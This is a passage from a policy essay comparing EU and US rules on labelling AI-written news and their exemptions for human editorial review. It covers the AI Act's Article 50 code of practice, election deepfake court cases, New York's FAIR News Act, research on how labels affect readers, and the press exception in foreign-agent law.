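The text must also communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so an AI-written endorsement counts as much as a news report. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, including politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. Its examples include a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a disease, and a storm warning. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels or most product advertisements. It would cover almost everything on a typical news site, except perhaps puzzles, horoscopes and routine match reports.

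The rule also covers text that a person wrote and AI then altered. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines generally left ordinary spelling and grammar corrections outside Article 50.

An editor's check removes only the AI label, so a paid endorsement still needs the notice that EU political advertising law requires.

### What a reviewer has to do

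The Act lets publishers choose between human review and editorial control. The European Commission defines human review, such as academic peer review, as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses the power to approve, change or reject a text for reasons of substance. Fact-checking is a minimum requirement for human review. It is also part of editorial control, under which the editor should also consider whether the sources are trustworthy.

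Correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough to qualify for the exemption, because a grammatically perfect article can still confuse a prosecutor with a murder suspect, as one Hoodline article did. An editorial policy doesn't count by itself, since editors may not follow it. The Commission also rejects automated review and "cursory editorial approval" by an editor who hasn't engaged with the substance. Without this last exclusion, an operator could qualify by paying someone to click "approve" on hundreds of drafts a day.

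The editor who read the AI article about Maria Ortiz but not the complaint it summarised would probably fail the Commission's test. US defamation law gives publishers little reason to check the article against the complaint when the person in the article is a candidate, but the EU rule gives them an incentive to do so by letting them omit the label.

The Commission is less clear about how much fact-checking is enough. Suppose an article makes 20 factual claims and the editor checks the five that could damage somebody's reputation. The editor has examined the substance deliberately, and a busy newsroom might do no more for a reporter's story. The Commission doesn't say whether the other 15 claims need a check. It lets publishers point to professional standards where those exist, so the answer may differ between a newspaper and a medical journal.

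The Commission gives eight examples of texts that do or don't qualify for the exemption.

| Text | What people did | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article that AI altered, or an AI summary of an article | The editor-in-chief exercised editorial control, and the publishing company holds responsibility | No |
| AI-supported translation of an article that a person wrote | A person reviewed the translation | No |
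| Academic blog post that AI altered | Colleagues reviewed it, and the research centre holds responsibility | No |
| AI-generated public safety warning | A public official approved it, and the agency holds responsibility | No |
| AI-generated sustainability report on a listed company's website | Professionals in relevant jobs, such as compliance, reviewed it | No |
| AI-generated articles about EU policy | Nobody deliberately reviewed or controlled them | Yes |
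| AI-generated articles that another AI system reviewed and edited | A human editor made a superficial grammar check | Yes |
| AI-generated, self-published book about climate change | Nobody competent reviewed it | Yes |

These are mostly easy cases. None involves one conscientious editor who reads every draft but doesn't have time to check it against the source, which could easily happen at a small outlet like South Shore News.

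### Changes after the editor has approved a text

A publisher can lose the exemption even after an editor has properly checked the text. If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after the editor signs off, the result counts as AI text again, and any substantive change voids the exemption.

Suppose an editor approves a story at noon. An hour later, the publisher's software shortens it for a phone app, writes a summary for the top of the page and translates it into Polish. Each version could contain an error that the editor never saw, so each needs its own review or a label. This applies even if a reporter wrote the original, since the Commission's examples of text within the rule include an AI summary of an article by a human author. A publisher that automatically translates everything might spend more on this than on checking the original drafts, because it needs a reviewer for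 every language.

### Who holds editorial responsibility

Under the guidelines, the responsible party must hold "the ultimate legal responsibility over the publication of the content", including its review. That party can be an individual, an editorial board or a company.

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 law on media services, defines editorial responsibility differently, as "effective control" over the selection and organisation of the material, regardless of whether national law makes the person in control liable. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the AI Act in line with media law, but treats the AI Act's version of editorial responsibility as a separate concept because research centres, public agencies and ordinary companies can hold it too. Different people could be responsible under the two definitions if a site's owner makes every decision and appoints an editor in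 name only. The owner has effective control, while national law may make the editor legally responsible.

Most operators could easily meet this condition. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites that Jean-Marc Manach found, and each could accept responsibility for all its sites through one company. The condition would still help regulators and injured readers, who would know whom to contact.

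The Commission therefore advises publishing the responsible party's identity and contact details somewhere easy to find, such as a website's terms and conditions. It is stricter about the AI label, which doesn't count as clear if it appears only in terms of use that people often don't read. So a determined complainant should be able to find the responsible company, but most readers will never see its name. The Act doesn't make publishing the name a condition of the exemption, so a site that ignored the advice could still argue that its owner holds responsibility.

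### What signatories of the code of practice promise

On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code that independent experts had drafted. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. AI developers can sign it as well as publishers, so the figure is not a count of news organisations.

Publishers that sign the second section of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) promise to put the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent label on any AI text they publish that doesn't qualify for the exemption. The label can go near the headline or elsewhere at the start of the text, and it may cover only the part that AI wrote or changed. They also promise to investigate well-supported reports of missing labels and correct mistakes without undue delay.

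Signatories that want to use the exemption must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must identify who has editorial responsibility and describe the procedures and staff that make the review adequate. It can be proportionate to the publisher's size and resources. Signatories also publish contact details for the responsible person, job or company.

Media companies can use their existing review procedures instead of writing a new policy if they qualify as media service providers under the Media Freedom Act and are subject to editorial standards and a regulatory or self-regulatory system. This spares established newsrooms some paperwork, but it makes the test depend partly on a publisher's status. Two sites with identical editing could have different obligations because only one belongs to a press council. The other can still qualify for the exemption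 by writing a short policy, which isn't a heavy burden.

It is uncertain whether fact-checking is also the minimum for media companies whose existing procedures require less. The Commission says its definitions are "without prejudice" to those procedures. A newspaper could read this as permission to continue as before, but the Commission also says cursory approval can't meet the condition, and it makes no express exception for newspapers.

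Publishers that sign the code can expect simpler supervision. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a fine if they do. Publishers that haven't signed must show another way that they comply, and will probably receive more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though, and Garina expects much to depend on how national authorities interpret the rules.

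The Act exempts AI text from labelling only if the text has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The code is also loosely worded on this point. It describes the text that needs a label as text without review "and where no natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility". Read literally, that wording would mean a site with a named owner never had to label anything, even if nobody read its articles. The code can't change the Act, so both conditions still apply.

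### How the record-keeping duties shrank

The first draft of the code, which the European Commission (2025) released in December, would have produced much more evidence. It would have required publishers using the exemption to keep "minimal documentation" showing that their AI texts had been reviewed. The documentation had to include the date of the review and approval, and a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address.

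The Norwegian Union of Journalists and the Swedish Union of Journalists objected to making publishers document their decisions to qualify for a journalistic exemption. In a joint letter, *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, they called the requirements an unacceptable formalisation of editorial work and argued that they would allow "indirect governmental oversight" of those decisions. Norway and Sweden protect press freedom in their constitutions, and their editors already work under legal and ethical rules. The unions wanted authorities to presume that certain media outlets with legal responsibility also exercise editorial control.

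The drafters made concessions in stages. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) published a second draft that dropped the dates and version references. It still required minimal documentation that texts had been reviewed, but it let media companies rely on their existing processes. Under the final code, other publishers are expected to have a general policy but don't have to document "individual instances" of review. The code doesn't create the presumption that the unions wanted, although the route for media companies comes close.

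The unions were right to worry about officials collecting approval records, which could show when a newspaper had approved each story. Dates and file names are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an editor can approve an article without reading it. But the records would have made some false claims easy to detect, such as a claim that one person had checked 300 articles approved between 9:00 and 9:20. The final code protects editors from such inspection, but leaves regulators with less evidence about operators who falsely claim to review their articles.

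### The same condition in the Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act also makes human review or editorial control a condition for advance notice when very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, restrict a media company's content. Since August 2025, media companies have been able to declare their status to these platforms. Before a platform suspends or restricts a declared outlet's content for breaking its terms of service, it must explain why and normally give the outlet 24 hours to respond. This doesn't protect illegal content.

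To get this protection, an outlet has to declare that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. It must also declare that it discloses its owners, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and is subject to editorial regulation or a widely recognised self-regulatory system.

A regional newspaper that posts unreviewed AI reports on council meetings can comply with the AI Act by labelling them, but it can't truthfully make the Article 18 declaration, which requires review even if the text is labelled. The declaration covers everything the outlet provides, with no exception for subjects of little public interest, so one unreviewed AI horoscope could be a problem if a platform took the wording literally.

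The additional declarations would exclude some political sites that can qualify for the exemption in Article 50(4). If a party owns a site and employs an editor to check its AI-written articles, the site doesn't have to label them as AI-generated, but it would struggle to claim editorial independence from the party.

Platforms decide whether to accept a declaration. If a platform has reasonable doubts about an outlet's regulatory status, it must ask the relevant regulator or self-regulatory body. Article 18 sets out no such procedure for doubts about the AI declaration, so the platform would have to either assess the outlet's editing on its own or accept the declaration.

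### Who would notice a missing label

National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce EU product safety rules, are responsible for most enforcement of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office handles AI text only if the publisher also developed both the general-purpose model and the system that produced the text. It could therefore supervise Google if Google published articles written by its own AI, but not a newspaper that used Google's AI to write them.

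An authority can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Those grounds may be hard to find, because a reader may not be able to tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a reporter, drafted by AI and checked by an editor, or drafted by AI and published without anyone reading it.

Watermarks could help with part of the problem by showing that a model produced a text, but even a perfect watermark wouldn't show whether anyone reviewed it. AI developers that sign the first section of the code promise to put an imperceptible mark in generated text longer than 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 words. The AI Act gave developers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply with its marking rules. The code states that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts, and developers may limit access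 to the detection tools to verified experts.

An authority could learn more about review by comparing a publisher's staffing with its output. Suppose a site's policy lists one reviewer who works eight hours a day, and the site publishes 240 AI-written articles a day. The reviewer has two minutes for each article, barely enough to read 500 words once. That would justify asking how the reviewer checks facts, though it wouldn't prove a violation. The authority could do this calculation without seeing drafts, sources or the history of any story.

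The Commission expects reviewers to check an article's facts against its sources. A rushed reviewer could truthfully sign a statement that they had read and approved the article, but not that they had checked its facts. The code requires neither statement for individual articles, so a publisher's policy could truthfully call either practice "human review". The publisher could also argue that a quick but attentive reading is enough because the Act says only "human review". A court might agree, since the requirement to check facts comes from non-binding guidelines.

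Unless the exemption applies, publishers have to label AI text that they publish on or after August 2, 2026, even if they generated it earlier. They don't have to label text that they published before that date. An operator with thousands of old articles could try to avoid the rule by backdating new ones, though search engines and web archives would often reveal this.

### Fines and publishers outside the EU

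The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, while a small content farm with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000.

The fine could be less than the cost of employing an editor, but the operator can also comply by adding a label, which costs almost nothing. The operator therefore has a financial reason to comply only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the income it expects to lose by admitting that AI wrote the articles. If the authorities catch one site in 50, the maximum fine of €12,000 has an expected cost of €240.

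Publishers outside the EU must follow the rule if they can foresee that people in the EU will use their AI output. The Commission says this includes posting a deep fake (a realistic AI-made image, recording or video) on the globally accessible internet. If the same reasoning applies to text, the rule covers nearly every public news site in the world, including a US site with a few readers in Dublin. The Commission exempts foreign publishers only when their content reaches people in the EU through channels they couldn't foresee or control.

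Enforcing the rule abroad would be much harder. A US newspaper chain with European subscribers has revenue and a reputation to protect, while the operators of CopyCop used invented journalists and replaced their network within days of its exposure. An authority could perhaps establish that one of their sites lacks a required label, but it would need to find someone to fine. Article 50(4) doesn't make the platforms that carry the articles responsible, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels.

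No authority appears to have announced a case over unlabelled AI text by early December 2026, four months after the rule took effect. In August, Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) had predicted that the new provisions might not change journalism overnight. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission rules from October under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year deadline for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years. These rules would rarely affect an ordinary news publisher, because they concern the AI Office and a publisher's case would go to a national authority.

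## US disclosure rules and their exceptions for the press

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act. Several states restrict faked media in elections, New York's legislature has voted to make newsrooms label AI-written articles, and a federal law requires agents of foreign governments to register. Some of these laws exempt the press, but New York's bill applies only to the news media.

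### Faked media in elections

State laws on election deepfakes mostly cover pictures, sound and video. California's laws cover "audio or visual media", so an AI-written endorsement with no pictures falls outside them. A news site needs an exception when it shows a fake to expose it or illustrates an article with an AI-made image of a candidate.

California's 2019 law restricted deceptive fakes of candidates in the last 60 days before an election. It exempted a "regularly published newspaper, magazine, or other periodical of general circulation", including an online one, that "routinely carries news and commentary of general interest". To qualify, the publication had to state clearly that the fake didn't show what the candidate had really said or done. Broadcasters had a similar exception for a "bona fide newscast", and satire needed no label.

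Because of the words "routinely" and "general interest", this is mainly a test of a publication's format. A content farm that publishes weather and sports every day could pass it, while the single-candidate Kalamazoo Beacon probably couldn't. The required warning is more useful than the test because viewers can learn from it that the clip is fake, no matter who publishes it.

A second California law, AB 2839 of 2024, was stricter. It prohibited deceptive fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Candidates could still post fakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air fakes, if they added a disclaimer. Broadcasters and websites also could not be sued for damages. Satirists had to state that their work "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

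Other states differ in what they restrict and whom they exempt. Hawaii's Act 191 covered only advertisements and, according to the court opinion published by FindLaw, exempted broadcasters. Minnesota makes it a crime to share some deepfakes of candidates before an election. Its law has no exception for parody, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by lawyers challenging the law. Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) restricts people and organisations "working in an official election capacity". That phrase would seem to exclude most news sites even without an exception.

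### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", made a video in July 2024 in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and signed AB 2839 that September. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

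Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* in August 2025. He found that it discriminated by singling out election topics, by punishing fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and by treating candidates, broadcasters and websites more leniently than people like Kohls. Any law with these features has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that the state must use the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but thought California had ignored milder options, such as answering fakes with more speech.

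He also rejected the satire label. It would have filled the whole screen in many of the videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

The lenient treatment of broadcasters therefore counted against AB 2839. A press exception makes it less risky to report on a fake, but it also gives challengers evidence of discrimination. AB 2839 would probably have failed even without the exception, because it punished only unflattering fakes. The Supreme Court accepted press exemptions from campaign finance law in *Austin* and *McConnell*, and no later decision clearly prohibits them.

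Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. He relied on Section 230, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California appealed in September 2025, and in March 2026 the challengers filed their answer, which defends the AB 2655 ruling.

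Judges in two other states have since ruled the same way. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in a suit by the Babylon Bee, a satire site, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Park found that the law discriminated "based on content and speaker" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). In September a federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The state's election regulator had by then accepted that the committee's AI-made mailers were satire, but only on the eve of a court hearing, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

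### The challenge to Minnesota's law

Minnesota's law is still in force because no court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls also sued over this law, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025, a trial judge refused to block it. The judge found that the law didn't cover Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody, and that Franson, who had shared an unlabelled copy, had waited too long to challenge a law she had voted for in 2023. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026.

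A judge also ruled that Elon Musk's company X Corp. hadn't shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). X amended its complaint, and the state has asked the court to dismiss that version for the same reason (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

In the Minnesota case, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, filed an expert's statement about the dangers of deepfakes, and the statement cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded it and held that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check what he filed. Courts thus already let lawyers use AI drafts but hold them responsible for what they file.

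### New York's FAIR News Act

The FAIR News Act would require a label at the top of the page, or at the start of a recording, on news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The final text, New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), defines news media as any publication or programming that provides news, weather, traffic, sports or entertainment reports, "regardless of the medium". The bill covers anything people can read in New York, so it would apply to both content farms and the New York Times, wherever they are based.

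The bill reverses the usual press exemption, since a campaign committee that had a chatbot write a leaflet would need the label only if the leaflet counted as news. This is a constitutional weakness. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ink and paper tax partly because it singled out the press.

The bill as introduced would also have required a worker with authority to "approve, deny, or modify" the system's decisions to review AI-made content before publication, according to the original text from the New York State Senate. The reviewed article would still have needed a label. The legislature removed the review requirement, along with protections for newsroom jobs and sources, before passing the bill.

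The main exception in the final bill lets a publisher omit the label if the content is "eligible for copyright registration". Calvert (2026) explains in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* that text written wholly by AI gets no copyright because it lacks a human author, but that using AI as an aid doesn't remove a work's protection. The exception could therefore cover many articles that a reporter wrote with some help from a chatbot.

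Copyright in an AI-drafted article is a poor guide to whether anyone checked the facts. Suppose one editor compares an AI draft about a council meeting with the recording, finds no mistakes and publishes it unchanged. Another editor never opens the recording but rewrites half of the same draft to make it livelier. The second editor probably has the stronger copyright claim, despite not having checked the facts.

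| Editor | New York's bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every fact, changed nothing | Label needed, because no person wrote the text | No label, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| Checked nothing, rewrote half for style | Probably no label, because the rewriting is human authorship | Probably needs a label under the Commission's guidelines |

The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). As of early December 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had not acted on it. She has until December 31 to sign or veto it. If she signs, it takes effect 60 days later.

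Governor Hochul's recent record gives supporters of the FAIR News Act some reason to worry. On November 20 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers, even though it too had passed almost unanimously. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She objected that it applied to every generative AI system regardless of context, even those used for art. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it covers news, which the First Amendment protects at least as strongly as the speech covered by the vetoed bill.

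### The arguments over the bill

Unions representing journalists, writers, actors and directors support the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, argues that newsrooms can change or ignore their own AI guidelines because "they're not enforceable", according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). He has a point about voluntary disclosure, since Russell and colleagues found that newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI.

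Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the state would be making news organisations carry its preferred message. He also worries about court orders against publication. The attorney general could ask a judge to stop a violation without proving that anyone was harmed. Since the violation is the missing label, a publisher could presumably comply by adding one. But a hostile attorney general could choose which newsrooms to take to court.

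Officials would also have to find out how a newsroom had produced an article. The bill doesn't define "substantially", and Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asks whether using AI to fix grammar is acceptable while using it for research is not. The bill lets the attorney general issue subpoenas, so an editor might have to hand over prompts and drafts to show that a reporter had written most of a story. The EU's final code avoids much of this by not requiring a record of each review.

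The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the bill would fall hardest on the smallest outlets. Printing a label costs almost nothing, but mistakes could be expensive. The penalty is $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and the bill doesn't specify whether every article is a separate offence. If a court decided that each one was, 100 unlabelled articles could cost $496,000. Small newspapers also appear to use more AI than large ones, based on the detector's results.

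Labour contracts offer another way to regulate newsrooms without involving the attorney general. *More complex by the day* (Bauder, 2026) reports that 57 of 283 contracts that the NewsGuild had negotiated contained language on AI. Such contracts can't help readers of a content farm, which has no journalists to form a union.

### Which standard would apply to a label

*Tornillo* protects a newspaper's choice of what to print, and a compulsory label adds words that its editor didn't choose. But US law requires many labels, from ingredient lists to the notices on campaign ads. How easily a label survives a legal challenge depends on the standard the court applies.

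| Standard | Where courts usually apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual disclosures in commercial advertising | The disclosure reasonably serves a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Exacting scrutiny | Reports and disclaimers in campaign finance | The disclosure has a substantial relation to an important interest |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech, and laws that single out speech by its content | The law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest |

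In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the lawyer's own services, and he had little constitutional interest in withholding it.

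The Court limited that reasoning in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that the order was probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. A second notice, which stated only that a clinic was unlicensed, failed even under the *Zauderer* standard, because California hadn't shown a real problem for the notice to solve and the required format was too burdensome.

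Supporters of the FAIR News Act can argue that its label is closer to Ohio's disclosure. The label is short and factual, and it describes the publisher's own product. A reader who pays for a newspaper might reasonably want to know whether a person wrote it.

Even so, strict scrutiny would probably apply, as Calvert also expects. *Zauderer* dealt with advertising, and a news article isn't an advertisement just because someone sells it. Mendez applied strict scrutiny in *Kohls*, citing *NIFLA* and a 2024 appeals court decision holding that even a pure "transparency" measure must survive strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. The appeals court decision doesn't bind courts in New York, which is in a different federal circuit. Rottman adds that the label isn't neutral, because newsrooms would have to single out one technology during a public dispute about it.

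Such a law may also fail exacting scrutiny, the middle standard. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites that sold political advertisements, including newspapers' sites, to publish who had bought each one and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. The Washington Post and other newspapers sued. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked the law as applied to the newspapers. It didn't have to choose between strict and exacting scrutiny, because the law failed both. Russian operatives had relied heavily on unpaid social media posts, which the law didn't cover, and the state had no good evidence that the operatives had bought advertisements on newspapers' sites. The law also burdened the newspapers by making them publish information and open their records to officials.

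*McManus* is an imperfect precedent for an AI label because Maryland made newspapers disclose facts about other people's advertisements, whereas New York's FAIR News Act would cover their own articles. But the appeals court was troubled by state officials supervising newsrooms, which the New York bill would also allow.

The bill's stated purposes could also hurt it in court. They include "a strong interest in the preservation of human news work". A court might accept that readers need accurate information but doubt that a state may use a label to discourage the use of AI in news and protect human jobs. To defend the label as information for readers, New York would need evidence that it helps them.

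### What labels do to readers

Most Americans want newsrooms to disclose when AI writes a story, but they trust a story less when it carries that disclosure, according to Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota, quoted by Bauder. The experiments give a fairly good estimate of the drop in trust.

Toff and Felix Simon, in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2025), showed AI-generated news articles to 1,483 Americans. Some saw a label disclosing the use of AI and others didn't. The label lowered trust in the news organisation by about half a point on an 11-point scale. Readers didn't rate the labelled articles as less accurate or less fair, so they apparently trusted the publisher less without finding fault with the text. The drop largely disappeared when the article also listed the sources the AI had used.

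Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024). Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, and even if a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The effect on any one headline is small, but it would apply to every accurate story that a newsroom labelled.

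Their second experiment, which varied what people were told "AI-generated" meant, helps to explain why. It found that readers were reacting to an assumption that software had written the whole headline without supervision. That assumption would often be right under the EU rule, because reviewed articles don't need a label, but often wrong under New York's bill, which requires the same label whether or not an editor has checked the draft.

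Labels may do less to counter political persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants saw a label attributing the text to an AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far participants changed their minds.

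People can distrust a publisher and still find an argument convincing, so these findings conflict less than they appear to. The AI label in the persuasion study also referred to an "expert" model, which may have reassured some readers. All three studies measured immediate reactions in a survey, so they can't show how readers would respond after seeing AI labels every day for a year. By then, readers might ignore the labels or learn which labelled outlets were reliable.

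The results are still discouraging for election coverage. A newsroom could lose some trust by labelling an accurate AI-written report, while an AI-written endorsement might keep most of its influence even when labelled. Readers would not learn from either label who had paid for the text.

### Foreign agents and the news exception

The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States at the direction of a foreign government, party or other foreign principal. They generally have to register with the Justice Department, disclose their funding, and label the material they distribute. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the Act's use of the term "political propaganda" for three Canadian films, reasoning partly that disclosure helped the public evaluate them.

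The Act's exception for the press covers only "bona fide news or journalistic activities". To qualify, a news service must be organised under US law, while a newspaper or magazine must be published in the United States and have an ownership statement on file with the Postal Service. US citizens must beneficially own at least 80% of the outlet, and any officers and directors must be US citizens. No foreign principal may own, direct, supervise, control, subsidise or finance the outlet, or determine any of its policies.

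Suppose a US citizen forms a Delaware company that runs an AI-written site about Ohio politics, and is its sole owner and director. A foreign ministry secretly pays $8,000 a month and sends a weekly list of subjects, which the owner pastes into the system's instructions. The company passes the tests of organisation and ownership and can call itself a news service, but it loses the exception because the ministry finances it and helps determine its policies.

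The result would be the same without the money if a ministry official wrote the software's instructions. On an automated site, those instructions are the editorial policy, and they are better evidence of control than a foreign official's occasional calls to a human editor. But if the owner independently told the software to rewrite articles from a foreign state's news agency, the site could probably keep the exception, because agreeing with a foreign government or copying its press doesn't make someone its agent.

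The exception does not require a person to read the articles. The words "if any" allow for an outlet with no officers or directors, although its owners would still have to meet the citizenship rule. The phrase "bona fide" might exclude a site that only generates propaganda, but the rules on ownership and control give a court a stronger basis for a decision, because it can apply them without judging the journalism.

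Proving control is much harder than applying the rule. In 2024 federal prosecutors alleged that two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT had secretly channelled nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos. That case involved bank transfers, well-paid commentators and many messages. An AI-written site needs far less money and perhaps only one American, so it would leave investigators less evidence. In February 2025 the Justice Department also limited criminal enforcement of the Act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage. The owner of a foreign-directed local news site might therefore not face criminal charges, even with no right to the exception.

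## Proposals to base exemptions on editorial accountability

A legislature that wanted to base press exemptions on accountability would first have to decide what to require. It could ask for a named person who answers for the publication, disclosure of who owns and funds it, human review of the articles' claims, a working corrections process, or records that an outsider can check. Existing laws use some of these. The EU waives its AI labeling requirement if text has had human review and someone is responsible for it, while the US federal exemption depends partly on ownership but doesn't require publishers to disclose their owners.

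### Five possible requirements

Naming a responsible person gives readers someone to contact and a court someone to summon, but it doesn't show that this person reads what the site publishes. A two-person newsroom could comply at almost no cost, though reporters who cover violent crime may not want a home address on the site, so the law would have to accept a lawyer's office instead. A content farm would invent an editor, as the South Florida Standard did, or pay a stranger to lend a name. Officials could catch invented editors by requiring publishers to file the name in a public register, with a penalty for false statements. Paid strangers would be harder to deal with, unless the named person were legally liable, because people would then charge more to lend their names.

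Disclosure of owners and funders matters most in election law, which aims to tell voters who is speaking. An outlet that lives on subscriptions could fill in the form in an afternoon. One that depends on a few local donors could lose some of them, because a shopkeeper who helps fund reporting on the mayor may stop if the mayor can read the list. A threshold would help, such as naming only people who provide more than a tenth of the outlet's income. An operator trying to get around the requirement would put a harmless-sounding nonprofit at the top of the ownership chain, and the disclosure would be accurate without showing voters who was behind the outlet. Arizona tries to prevent this in campaign spending by tracing money back to its original source, but that would mean a lot of bookkeeping for a two-person outlet.

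Human review takes the most staff time of any requirement, because publishers must repeat it for every article. If two people publish six AI-drafted articles a day and spend 22 minutes checking each one, review takes more than two hours of staff time a day. Review shows that someone had a chance to catch mistakes and decide whether the story was worth running. A content farm can fake it by having an employee or software click "approve", and readers would not be able to tell.

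An ordinary reader can test a corrections process by reporting a wrong vote count and seeing whether the outlet fixes it. This test shows whether the outlet responds to complaints, but not how careful it was before publication. A two-person outlet can handle a few complaints a week, but an opponent with a chatbot could send hundreds. A content farm can easily comply with a corrections requirement by having its software delete every article that draws a complaint. Its corrections record would then look better than a newspaper's, and a politician could remove a true story from the site just by objecting to it.

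Records can show when an article changed, who approved it, and whether the supposed reviewer was at work that day. Publishing software already saves much of this, so storage costs little. But a hostile official who demands the records could find a confidential source in the drafts, and a content farm could generate approval logs as easily as it generates articles. Payroll filings and bank statements would be harder to fake because other people hold them, and they reveal less about a newsroom's sources. A regulator who doubts that a site has an editor should ask for proof of wages before drafts.

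A campaign could honestly meet most of these requirements. Suppose it pays the candidate's nephew to run an AI-written site about the race, and he puts his name on it, reads every article, corrects every mistake and keeps perfect logs. The articles would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that the campaign pays for them unless he also had to disclose the funding. Careful review is a good reason to exempt a publisher from AI labeling, but not from disclosing its funders.

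### How many articles one editor can check

An editor who has to approve 300 articles in eight hours without a break has 96 seconds for each. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read 400 words once, and many news articles are longer.

The table assumes that each article has 500 words and makes 20 factual claims, and that an editor needs one minute to check each claim. One minute is optimistic for a report on a public meeting, because the editor has to find the right passage in the recording.

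| What the editor does | Minutes per article | Articles in eight hours | Editors needed for 300 articles |
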